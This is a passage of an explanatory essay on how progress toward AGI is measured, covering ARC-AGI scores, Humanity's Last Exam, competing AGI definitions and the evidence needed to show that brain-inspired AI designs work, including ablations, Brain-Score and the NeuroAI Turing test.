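|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | About 20% (best contest entry, 2020) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with rules that combine several steps | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
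| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup) |

The first ARC contest, in 2020, had 913 teams. The winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, such as "flip the grid", until one fitted the examples. Programs of this kind dominated for three years. In the 2024 contest, the best deep learning entries briefly retrained a network on each new puzzle's examples and reached 53.5%. A month later, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

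People take about 30 seconds on a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues reported in their May 2025 paper *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% on the second version. ARC Prize reported that by December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, while the winner of that year's contest, which had to run on limited hardware, got 24%. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026.

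The third version tests whether a system can explore and choose its own goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the first serves as a tutorial. For each level,

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the tutorial level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7%. Scores below 1% in March therefore mean that the models had hardly got started.

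ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level on first sight, not that a typical person can finish them all. The human baseline for a level also counts only the players who completed it. GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median of these successful players.

### Which setup is the fair one?

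By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but only with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Unlike the standard setup, this software keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

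This dispute began before Astra. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%, and OpenAI objected that the official software threw away the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that standard conditions keep comparisons between companies fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

Both sides have a point, because the two setups test different things. The standard setup is like testing someone who forgets their thoughts after every move and has only a notebook. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in that setup, depending on how long it reasoned. In the adapted setup, which preserved its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a code interpreter,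 which it used to write maze solvers and models of the games. The human players had no such tools, so that result can't be compared with theirs.

Tailored software can also hide a model's lack of generality when its developers have in effect solved part of the problem themselves. ARC Prize hired researchers to build helper software around three of the public games and then tried it on others. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

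Scores may also depend on perception, since people see a coloured picture while a model may receive the same grid as thousands of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize disagrees because models could solve some games through the ordinary interface once someone gave them the right strategy. That evidence is not decisive, because a hand-built strategy can also identify which features of the grid matter.

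### What the fast saturation shows

ARC-AGI-1 held out for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for about 15 months and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six.

Contamination could explain some of this. ARC Prize keeps its scored puzzles private, which stops a model from memorising them. But a company can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, and can repeat this millions of times. The trained model then needs little adaptation to solve the private puzzles. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions of the test, intentionally or not. Its best clue came from Google's Gemini 3. The prompt contained grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC, yet in its reasoning Gemini called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", which is the colour code ARC uses.

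On the results page, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%, respectively. If the puzzles measured a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, these models should have done better on unfamiliar games. Some of the gap may come from the setup, which the page doesn't specify, but the scores are good evidence that a system can get good at the puzzles without gaining the general ability Chollet wanted them to measure.

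For the third version of its test, ARC Prize made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them. It tests companies' models on 55 of the private games, and there is a small risk that these leak because the models run on the companies' own servers. It keeps another 55 offline for contests. Outsiders can't rule out that a company trained its model on thousands of games it made itself, but nobody has shown that one did. Such training would also have to teach something fairly general to help with games designed to be different from the public ones.

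Ordinary commercial models have also become much better at learning such games without adapted software. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% in March and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, both through a minimal interface where the model keeps its own notes.

Each version did identify something that the models of its day couldn't do. People were wrong to conclude that deep networks would remain unable to do it. ARC Prize's April paper argued that reasoning models work only where they already know the subject and can check their answers exactly, while human reasoning has no such limit. In July ARC Prize still described the games as easy for people and hard for current AI. It also expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they could win, but has since said this was wrong, because a model that understands a game plays about as efficiently as a human.

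ARC-AGI is still not a test of human-likeness. Whether a model learns as efficiently as a person depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions, money or prior experience. The benchmark counts only actions, partly because they are the easiest to compare. The best-scoring run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13.

### Exams and human psychology

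Humanity's Last Exam takes nearly the opposite approach to ARC by testing expert knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked specialists in many subjects for difficult questions with definite answers. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported that the best model scored 8% in early 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

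The starting score was low partly because the organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had got wrong. A high score shows wide knowledge and good technical reasoning, but it doesn't show general intelligence, because we count human experts as generally intelligent and none of them could do well outside a few subjects. The exam also gives a system no chance to learn anything.

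*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests and came out of a century of statistical work on which mental abilities go together. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it splits this into ten abilities worth 10% each. Its co-authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who disagree about much else in AI.

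| Ability (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores of zero for long-term storage match the complaint that LLMs don't keep learning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which engineers use a strength to cover a weakness, such as by giving a model a huge document every time because it can't remember it. They also say the total score can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would be like a person with amnesia.

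*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore proposes a score that penalises unevenness. It replaces the plain average with a family of averages:

score = (average of sᵖ) ^ (1/p)

Here s is the score on each ability, from 0 to 1, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p at 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With p at 0.5, GPT-5 scores 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a single zero makes the whole score 0. Whether GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it therefore depends on the choice of p, which no experiment can settle.

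Human tests also rely on assumptions about the people taking them. A blind person couldn't score above 90% on this definition despite being generally intelligent. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan argues that IQ tests reflect test-takers' culture and surroundings. Teenagers now pass calculus classes, which would have been almost unthinkable a few centuries ago, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

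In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which also lists ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what you know). It proposes that test items be private and checked by an independent group, and that a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education take the same tests with the same tools. Each system would get a percentile for each faculty and no overall score. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, tools included, because they expect companies to disclose less and less about how the parts work.

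The framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) has no results yet. Good tests exist for problem solving and knowledge, but there are large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly announced a public contest to build tests for these four abilities.

One threshold proposed by Burnell and colleagues, scoring above the human median on all ten faculties, is stricter than it looks. They say a system that met it would match at least half of the sample, but very few people are above the median on everything. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is larger, but it is probably still far below half. A system could miss this threshold and still be as capable overall as most people.

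### Levels of AGI

Shane Legg also helped to write DeepMind's earlier framework. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate systems on how many tasks they can do and how well they do them. The levels for general systems run as follows, with the upper thresholds as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises them:

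1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.
3. Expert: at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at the 99th percentile.
5. Superhuman: better than everyone.

Each system is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so its French is judged against that of French speakers. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 in 2023, and their September 2025 revision still listed level 2 as not yet achieved. They think level 2 comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI. There is no agreed list of tasks, so placing a system at a level is a matter of judgement. A system could also meet the "most tasks" requirement by being excellent at 60% of them and useless at the rest.

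The first principle in "Levels of AGI" is to judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper, which introduced the term AGI, described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. "Levels of AGI" argues that the success of transformers shows such comparisons with the brain to be unnecessary. That is reasonable for human-level AI, but it means that a system could reach level 5, the highest level, without being human-like at all.

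### The embodied Turing test

Zador and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend mainly on language. A robotic or simulated animal passes their embodied Turing test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The researchers suggest starting with worms and flies and working up to primates, using large sets of recorded animal behaviour for comparison.

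Passing would show that a machine can control a body flexibly in an unpredictable world, which none of the tests above measures, but it would show little about language or mathematics. Zador and colleagues expect the remaining step to human-level intelligence to be fairly small, because perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought in very little time. AI has so far developed in the opposite order. It can already prove mathematical theorems, but no robot can yet cope in whatever kitchen it is put in, so a machine doesn't seem to need perception and movement as a foundation for abstract thought.

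No AI was close to passing when the paper appeared, and none is publicly known to have passed since. There has been partial progress. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated rat's body to copy the recorded movements of real rats. The simulated rat could run, rear and groom, but it was following recordings, whereas a real rat decides for itself what to do next. The researcher Aran Nayebi still called generalised embodied intelligence AI's grand challenge in an April 2025 interview (Middlebrooks, 2025, *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*).

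The test could also mislead, because copying recordings can produce convincing movement for a few minutes, much as a persona prompt produces convincing chat. A fair test would have to change the surroundings, for example by breaking the beaver's dam.

### Comparing errors and learning curves

Anyone who wants to know whether a system is human-like needs to look past its total score, because two solvers can both get 90% and fail on completely different items. Researchers can compare their mistakes with

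error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each label 90% of a set of photographs correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree (both right or both wrong) on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they agree on 91%, their consistency is 0.5, so they mislabel many of the same photographs. If they agree on 83%, it is about 0.06. In 2020 Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann found that convolutional networks agreed with people barely more than chance predicts, but agreed closely with one another.

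Errors shared with people are harder to interpret in LLMs. People are more willing to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, and Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendency in LLMs. The models may reason as people do, or they may only have learned to imitate the results of this bias from text written by people who have it. Shared errors are stronger evidence of human-like reasoning when the models could not have picked them up from their training data.

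A learning curve, which plots skill against experience, gives more information than a single final score. Frank compared the learning curves of children and GPT-2 and found that children's word learning speeds up, unlike GPT-2's. The order of mistakes matters too. Many English-speaking children first say "went", switch to "goed" as they learn the rule for regular verbs, and then return to "went".

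In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network that went through the same stages as children do when learning the past tense, and many people took this as a sign that it learned as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that the temporary drop in its accuracy on irregular verbs came from the training schedule. The network first saw ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then suddenly 410 more, mostly regular. Children's vocabulary doesn't change that abruptly. A human-like learning curve is therefore convincing only if the learner also had a human-like sequence of experience, which is one reason to train models on recordings of what children hear and see.

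### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Other definitions give other answers about the same model:

| Definition of AGI | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester: effective in a specific domain under close supervision | Yes | Forrester says that Astra meets the definition it had published 13 months earlier |
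| ARC Prize: learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not established | It beat people on action counts, but only in closed-ended games |
| Morris and colleagues, level 2: matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Probably not | It matched paid freelancers on only about a fifth of projects |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | Almost certainly not | Its weights don't change after release, so its long-term storage depends on notes |
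| METR: automates nearly all non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects | No | Epoch's staff could not hand over most of their own tasks to it |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | No answer | The scale has no pass mark and nobody can calculate it |

The definitions at the top and bottom of this table hardly describe the same concept. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* uses a definition that a good customer service program might satisfy. METR's definition, which covers projects that take months, would exclude many individual people.

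The verdict from Hendrycks and colleagues is the least certain of the negative ones. Their website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the systems of 2025 fail the Hendrycks definition because their abilities are so uneven, but notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performance under careful prompting is enough. If saved notes count as long-term memory, Astra would score well above zero on storage.

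In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd applied four prominent definitions to the models of early 2026 and found that the models met none of them. He also argued that building the right software around the models is a large part of the problem, in reply to people who said the raw intelligence was already there and needed only that software. Some of his examples are already out of date, but his objection still applies to the gap between 70.3% and 100%.

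Only Chollet's definition and ARC Prize's, which follows it, include how a system learns. The others concern what a system can do, so Astra could satisfy them all and still need thousands of times as much text as a person does.

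## What would show that a design works because it resembles the brain

Even if a system passed all of these tests, its resemblance to the brain might have nothing to do with its success. The clearest example of this problem so far is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which beat far larger models on ARC-AGI-1. Its designers credited an idea based on the cortex, but other researchers then got nearly the same score without that idea.

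A good score shows only that a system does well. Researchers need further evidence to show that a particular brain-like feature causes that performance, and still more to show that the feature helps a machine for the same reason it helps a brain.

### Six requirements

Before building a network, designers should name the brain feature they are copying, the ability they expect it to improve, and roughly how big the improvement should be. Otherwise, they could find a matching feature after the network succeeds, because the brain has so many. For example, a network that repeats its layers looks like the cortex's feedback loops, and a network with mostly inactive units looks like the cortex's sparse firing.

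Gershman (2024) explains in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that this is hard for designers because nobody can copy every detail of a brain, so a designer needs a theory of which details matter before looking at the data. That theory has often come from outside biology. For example, the idea that sensory neurons use efficient codes came from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communications engineering.

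The next requirement is an ablation, to rule out that some other part of the system explains its performance. Deleting the brain-like feature would also remove weights and computation, so the experimenter should replace it with something of the same size that isn't brain-like, as Dhiman did when he reshuffled some of the fly's connections.

*Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences during audiovisual integration* (Tugsbayar et al., 2026) used a good design for testing this. It compared networks that combined sights and sounds and differed only in their feedback from higher layers to lower ones. The feedback changed how the networks behaved, especially in a network whose connections followed the layout of the human brain. That network relied somewhat more on vision, as people do. This is evidence that feedback can make a network more human-like in one respect,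 but not that it makes the network more capable.

The comparison also needs a strong baseline with equal data, computation and tuning. People usually check the data and computation but forget the tuning. Suppose two designs are equally good, and each one's score varies across training settings with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the designers try 50 settings for their own system and one for its rival, their best result will be about 4.5 points ahead on average. ARC Prize found a gap of roughly that size between HRM and a plain transformer that nobody had tuned.

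The test should include kinds of task that the system's designers did not have in mind. Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's system, has the geometry of rigid objects built in, which helps with mugs and would presumably help with spanners, but would not help with a folded shirt. A new rotation of a familiar mug is a new test item but not a new kind of task, so the designers' knowledge of the problem could still explain a good score.

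The gain should also persist as models and datasets grow. Otherwise the feature may only be making up for a shortage of data, as the structure of convolutional networks did in Google's image experiment. One way to measure this is to find how much more data a plain network needs to match the new design. If it needs four times as much at every size, the feature is worth having in a huge model, but if the difference disappears as the models grow, a company with plenty of data can ignore the feature.

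A design for a small robot doesn't have to outperform others at large scale, though. When Harvard set up its Kempner Institute, Gershman suggested to the directors that they limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb. They didn't do so, but it would have been a fair test of the claim that the brain's advantage is efficiency.

Finally, people who did not design the system should get the same result, preferably with their own code and data. This rules out bugs, lucky runs and selective reporting.

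Few projects in any part of AI meet all six requirements, and a design can be interesting without meeting them. A named feature, a good ablation and a fair baseline are enough to show that the feature helps with one kind of task. Showing that it leads to general intelligence also requires testing it on new kinds of task and at a larger scale.

### What AI has really borrowed

Supporters of brain-inspired AI often argue from history instead. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, opens by saying that AI's major leaps, including convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and attention, share an origin in neuroscience. It adds that academic researchers produced the major architectures and industry only scaled them up. That is wrong about two of these examples. Yann LeCun and his colleagues developed their convolutional network at Bell Labs, and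 the attention-based transformer came from Google.

Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, analysed citations between neuroscience and AI in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He wrote that AI's recent achievements "owe neuroscience surprisingly little" in their mechanisms, and found that much of what AI researchers borrow from neuroscience consists of classical concepts.

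With convolutional networks, neuroscience came first and clearly helped. Hubel and Wiesel began publishing their recordings from the cat's visual cortex in 1959, Kunihiko Fukushima based a network on them in 1980, and LeCun's group trained a convolutional network with backpropagation in 1989.

But as Gershman points out, Hubel and Wiesel's recordings contradicted the assumption in these networks that every unit in a convolutional layer detects the same pattern in a different place. The cells they recorded had fields of view that differed in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, and in 1974 they reported that the fields get larger away from the centre of gaze.

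The assumption that every position can use the same weights is unrealistic, but it was very useful. A layer that looks at a 28-by-28-pixel image through 5-by-5-pixel windows has 576 window positions. It would need 14,400 weights if each position had its own, but it needs only 25 if all positions share them. So the cortex supplied the idea of small detectors in layers, while much of the reduction in weights came from ignoring how real cells vary. Gershman also allows that the visual system's irregularities may be useful in ways nobody has worked out yet.

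**Reinforcement learning and dopamine.** In this case the engineering came first. Sutton published the temporal difference algorithm in 1988. It learns V, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, by correcting the estimate with an error:

error = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a monkey always gets juice (r = 1) after a light, and γ is 1. Before it learns this, the juice is a surprise and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once it has learned, the light has a value of 1, so the juice is expected and the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error of 1 now comes when the light appears. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

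Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys showed the same pattern in dopamine neurons, which fired at the unexpected juice, later fired at the light instead, and went quiet when the juice didn't come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the match with the algorithm in 1997, nine years after Sutton's paper. *NeuroAI and Beyond* itself says that Sutton and Andrew Barto had arrived at the signal independently, so the signal is an odd example of AI borrowing from the brain.

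Sutton and Barto were interested in studies of animal learning from the start. Gershman notes that their 1981 and 1990 papers on conditioning draw on largely the same experiments, but only the later one has the algorithm. He infers that the progress came from understanding the engineering problem better. This seems right, though their interest in animal learning may be why they chose that problem.

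Neuroscientists and engineers seem to have arrived at replay separately. David Marr suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus stores experiences and later passes them to the cortex. In 1992 the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had a learning program store its experiences and train on them repeatedly, mainly because new experience was hard to get. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported replay in sleeping rats in 1994.

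DeepMind then built an Atari-playing program that used replay, which it described in *Nature* in 2015 as a biologically inspired mechanism. On the game *Breakout*, the program scored about 317 with replay and about 10 when the researchers trained it without replay.

Replay worked, but probably not because it closely copied the hippocampus. DeepMind's program picked old moments at random, whereas the hippocampus often replays events in sequence. Random selection helps because successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network trained on them in order becomes unstable. Neuroscience may still have helped the idea get a trial, since Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on the hippocampus and memory.

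Researchers mostly found attention's resemblance to the brain after they had designed it. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to translation networks that had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers. This let the network use information from each word. The transformer's designers then removed the word-by-word processing, largely so that chips could work on all the words at once. The name "attention" comes from psychology, but neither step relied on a finding about neurons. Later, James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Tim Behrens found that a transformer that learns its own position signals can develop units that behave like the brain's place and grid cells.

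According to Stanford University, the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argues that AI doesn't need to follow the latest neuroscience. Transformers are good evidence for his view.

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page lists two replies to Duarte. One is that citations underestimate neuroscience's influence because people also carry ideas between the fields, which fits the example of Hassabis and replay. The other is that the number of neuro-inspired AI papers is rising, but this is weaker evidence because the same is true of nearly every kind of AI paper.

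David Sussillo, a neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta, co-wrote the 2022 paper that called neuroscience an essential driver of AI. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an October interview with him, describes the two fields as having diverged. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term. *NeuroAI and Beyond* makes a stronger claim, that the next set of ideas in AI will most likely come from NeuroAI.

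A list of successes can't show whether the brain is a good place to look for ideas. Someone would also have to count the failures, then compare the success rate of brain-inspired ideas with that of ideas from mathematics, physics or trial and error. Nobody in this argument has offered such a count.

### Measuring resemblance

Some researchers measure how brain-like a network is directly. The best-known measure for vision is Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf, James DiCarlo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The basic method goes like this:

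1. Researchers show a set of images to monkeys and record from neurons in the visual cortex.
2. They show the same images to a network and record the activity of its units.
3. For each neuron, they fit a weighted sum of the units that predicts the neuron's response to some of the images.
4. They use that sum to predict the neuron's response to the other images, and measure the correlation with what the neuron really did.
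5. They divide by the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the neuron's own unreliability allows.

If the predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.45 and the ceiling is 0.75, the score is 0.6. Brain-Score combines such scores from several visual areas with a comparison of the errors networks and primates make.

In the 2018 results, networks that recognised objects better also tended to have higher brain scores. But the relationship was weak among networks that got more than about 70% of ImageNet photographs right, so a higher brain score was not a reliable sign of better performance in that group.

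The same method works for language. In 2024, Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues scanned five people while they read 1,000 varied sentences. They then fitted a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of GPT-2 XL to predict activity in the brain's language areas. On sentences not used in the fitting, the predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.56.

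The researchers then used the model to select new sentences predicted to produce very strong or very weak responses, and scanned different people reading them. The sentences chosen for strong responses raised activity about 86% above the response to ordinary sentences, and those chosen for weak responses lowered it by about 97%. This is much better evidence than a correlation alone, because the researchers used the model to control brain activity in people whose data had not been used to build it.

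Other matches between LLMs and brains are much less impressive. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed three popular datasets in 2024. Earlier researchers had often split the data at random, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both the fitting set and the test set. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring moments look alike whatever the person is reading. With random splits, a feature that only marked which moments were close together predicted brain activity better than the LLMs did. With a stricter split, sentence length and position fully accounted for the apparent match between the brain and an untrained GPT-2 on one of the datasets.

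### What Bowers and his colleagues object to

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argued in 2023 that prediction scores are the wrong kind of evidence. A network can predict a neuron's activity using a feature that is only correlated with what the neuron responds to. Psychologists usually address this problem by varying one feature at a time, and networks tested this way often behave unlike people. For example, many networks recognise objects by texture, while people rely more on shape.

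Suppose a neuron responds only to animals, and a network unit responds only to green backgrounds. Half the photographs in a test show animals and half show vehicles, with 90% of the animals and 10% of the vehicles on grass. The unit's activity then correlates with the neuron's at 0.8, which makes the unit look very brain-like. If researchers instead photograph every animal and vehicle both on grass and on concrete, the correlation drops to zero.

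Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply to a later version of this argument. Malhotra and Bowers had claimed that networks predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that responds to whole objects, largely by picking up the backgrounds of the images. Feather and colleagues answer that neurons in this area carry information about more than the object's category, backgrounds included, so a good model should capture that too. This is a fair reply, but the general worry remains, because photographs in which two features go together can't show which one the neuron or the network is using. Feather and colleagues accept that controlled experiments are compatible with their approach.

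Their own proposal deals with a different weakness, which is that a brain score has no pass mark. In the NeuroAI Turing test, a network passes if it is as similar to one animal's brain as another animal's brain is. It also has to match the animal's behaviour. Formally, the researchers choose a measure of similarity, M, and compare two sets of results:

- M(animal i, animal j), for every pair of animals
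- M(network, animal i), for every animal

The network passes if the two sets are statistically indistinguishable and the network isn't systematically further from the animals than they are from one another.

Suppose three monkeys have similarities of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 with one another, and a network's similarities to them are 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70. The network is at about 91% of the monkeys' level, but its highest similarity is below their lowest. With only three numbers on each side, a standard rank test can't give a p-value below 0.10, so the difference can't be significant at the usual 5% level. The network would fail only the second condition, and the word "systematically" leaves some room for judgement about that. This is a practical problem because many monkey experiments use only two or three animals.

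On real data, Feather and colleagues report that networks reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal level on common tests of the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, and nearly as high a level in the mouse's visual cortex. They conclude that the field needs harder tests. Networks are far below the animal-to-animal level on recordings from the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys tracking a ball they couldn't see.

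Passing would also be different from being intelligent. Feather and colleagues say that a model with superhuman abilities would generally not count as brain-like, because those abilities would distinguish it from a human. Spiking networks are more biologically realistic than ordinary networks but often predict brain activity and behaviour worse, so copying the brain's parts doesn't reliably produce brain-like activity.

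### Whether the resemblance of LLMs helps the case

Nobody designed GPT-2 to resemble the brain, yet it predicts activity in the brain's language areas fairly well. This mostly weakens the case for brain-inspired architectures, because if training an ordinary network on text produces some of the brain's internal patterns, engineers may not need to copy the brain to get them. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, goes further and calls transformers the best computational model we have of higher functions such as language and reasoning.

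This evidence is limited in two ways. It is strongest for vision and language, where a network and a brain process the same images or sentences and have to keep track of much the same things. Two very different machines that both represent a sentence will share some of its structure. A match in vision or language is also weak evidence about how a system learns, keeps memories or chooses goals, which Byrnes, Hawkins and Sutton think are missing.

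The other reason is that networks may match the brain well in perception but badly in the dorsomedial frontal cortex, an area involved in predicting what will happen next. If so, the gaps may show what is worth copying, but someone would still need to show that closing them makes a network more capable. Feather and colleagues think it is still unclear which biological constraints, if any, matter for the brain's internal patterns.

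Gershman suggests a weaker use for resemblance, which he calls convergence. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, as happened with temporal difference learning, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least for human-like intelligence. He says convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient, and warns against reducing the brain to one number, because researchers would then optimise the number. Neuroscientists disagree about whether large models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported in November.

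### How far a benchmark win should move you

Bayes' theorem gives a way to keep the different kinds of evidence in proportion. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the feature helps) / P(evidence if it doesn't)

Suppose a new design has a feature taken from the brain, and before seeing any results you think there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that the feature makes the design better. These numbers are made up for illustration.

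The designers report that their brain-inspired model beats a well-known one on a benchmark. If the brain-like feature helps, a win is fairly likely, say 60%. But the design also has a new training method and more tuning, so it might win 30% of the time even if the feature does nothing. A win is therefore twice as likely if the feature helps, which raises the odds that it does from 0.25 to 0.5, or from a probability of 20% to 33%.

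Now suppose that designers publish their wins but not their losses. You might then hear about a win 95% of the time if the feature helps and 90% of the time if it doesn't, so hearing about one raises the probability that the feature helps only from 20% to 21%. A published win is almost no evidence that the feature helps if you don't know what else the team tried.

Next, someone outside the team replaces the feature with an ordinary part of the same size. If the feature really helps, the gain disappears 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the gain disappears only 10% of the time, by chance or because of a mistake in the experiment. Starting again from 33%:

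| Result of the ablation | Calculation | Probability that the feature helps |
|---|---|---|
| The gain disappears | 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 4 | 80% |
| The gain remains | 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 | 10% |

An ablation, which removes the brain-like feature and retests the model, is much stronger evidence about the feature than the original win, whichever way it turns out. If the gain remains without the feature, you should be more sceptical of the feature than you were before the win. Readers should have reached roughly this conclusion about HRM's hierarchy on puzzles.

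An 80% chance that the feature helps on this benchmark also doesn't imply an 80% chance that copying the brain is the way to general intelligence, because the feature might help only with Sudoku, or engineers might have found it without studying the brain.

### Rating five projects

The ratings below are judgements about the published evidence, and "not shown" doesn't mean that a project will fail. HRM-Text is the language model that uses HRM's design, and internal-complexity networks use fewer but more realistic neurons. Flourish is the startup that wants to run a brain-like AI on 20 to 50 watts.

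| | Monty | HRM | HRM-Text | Internal-complexity networks | Flourish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature named in advance | Yes: models of objects learned through movement | Yes: fast and slow modules | Yes: the same | Yes: richer neurons | Only broadly |
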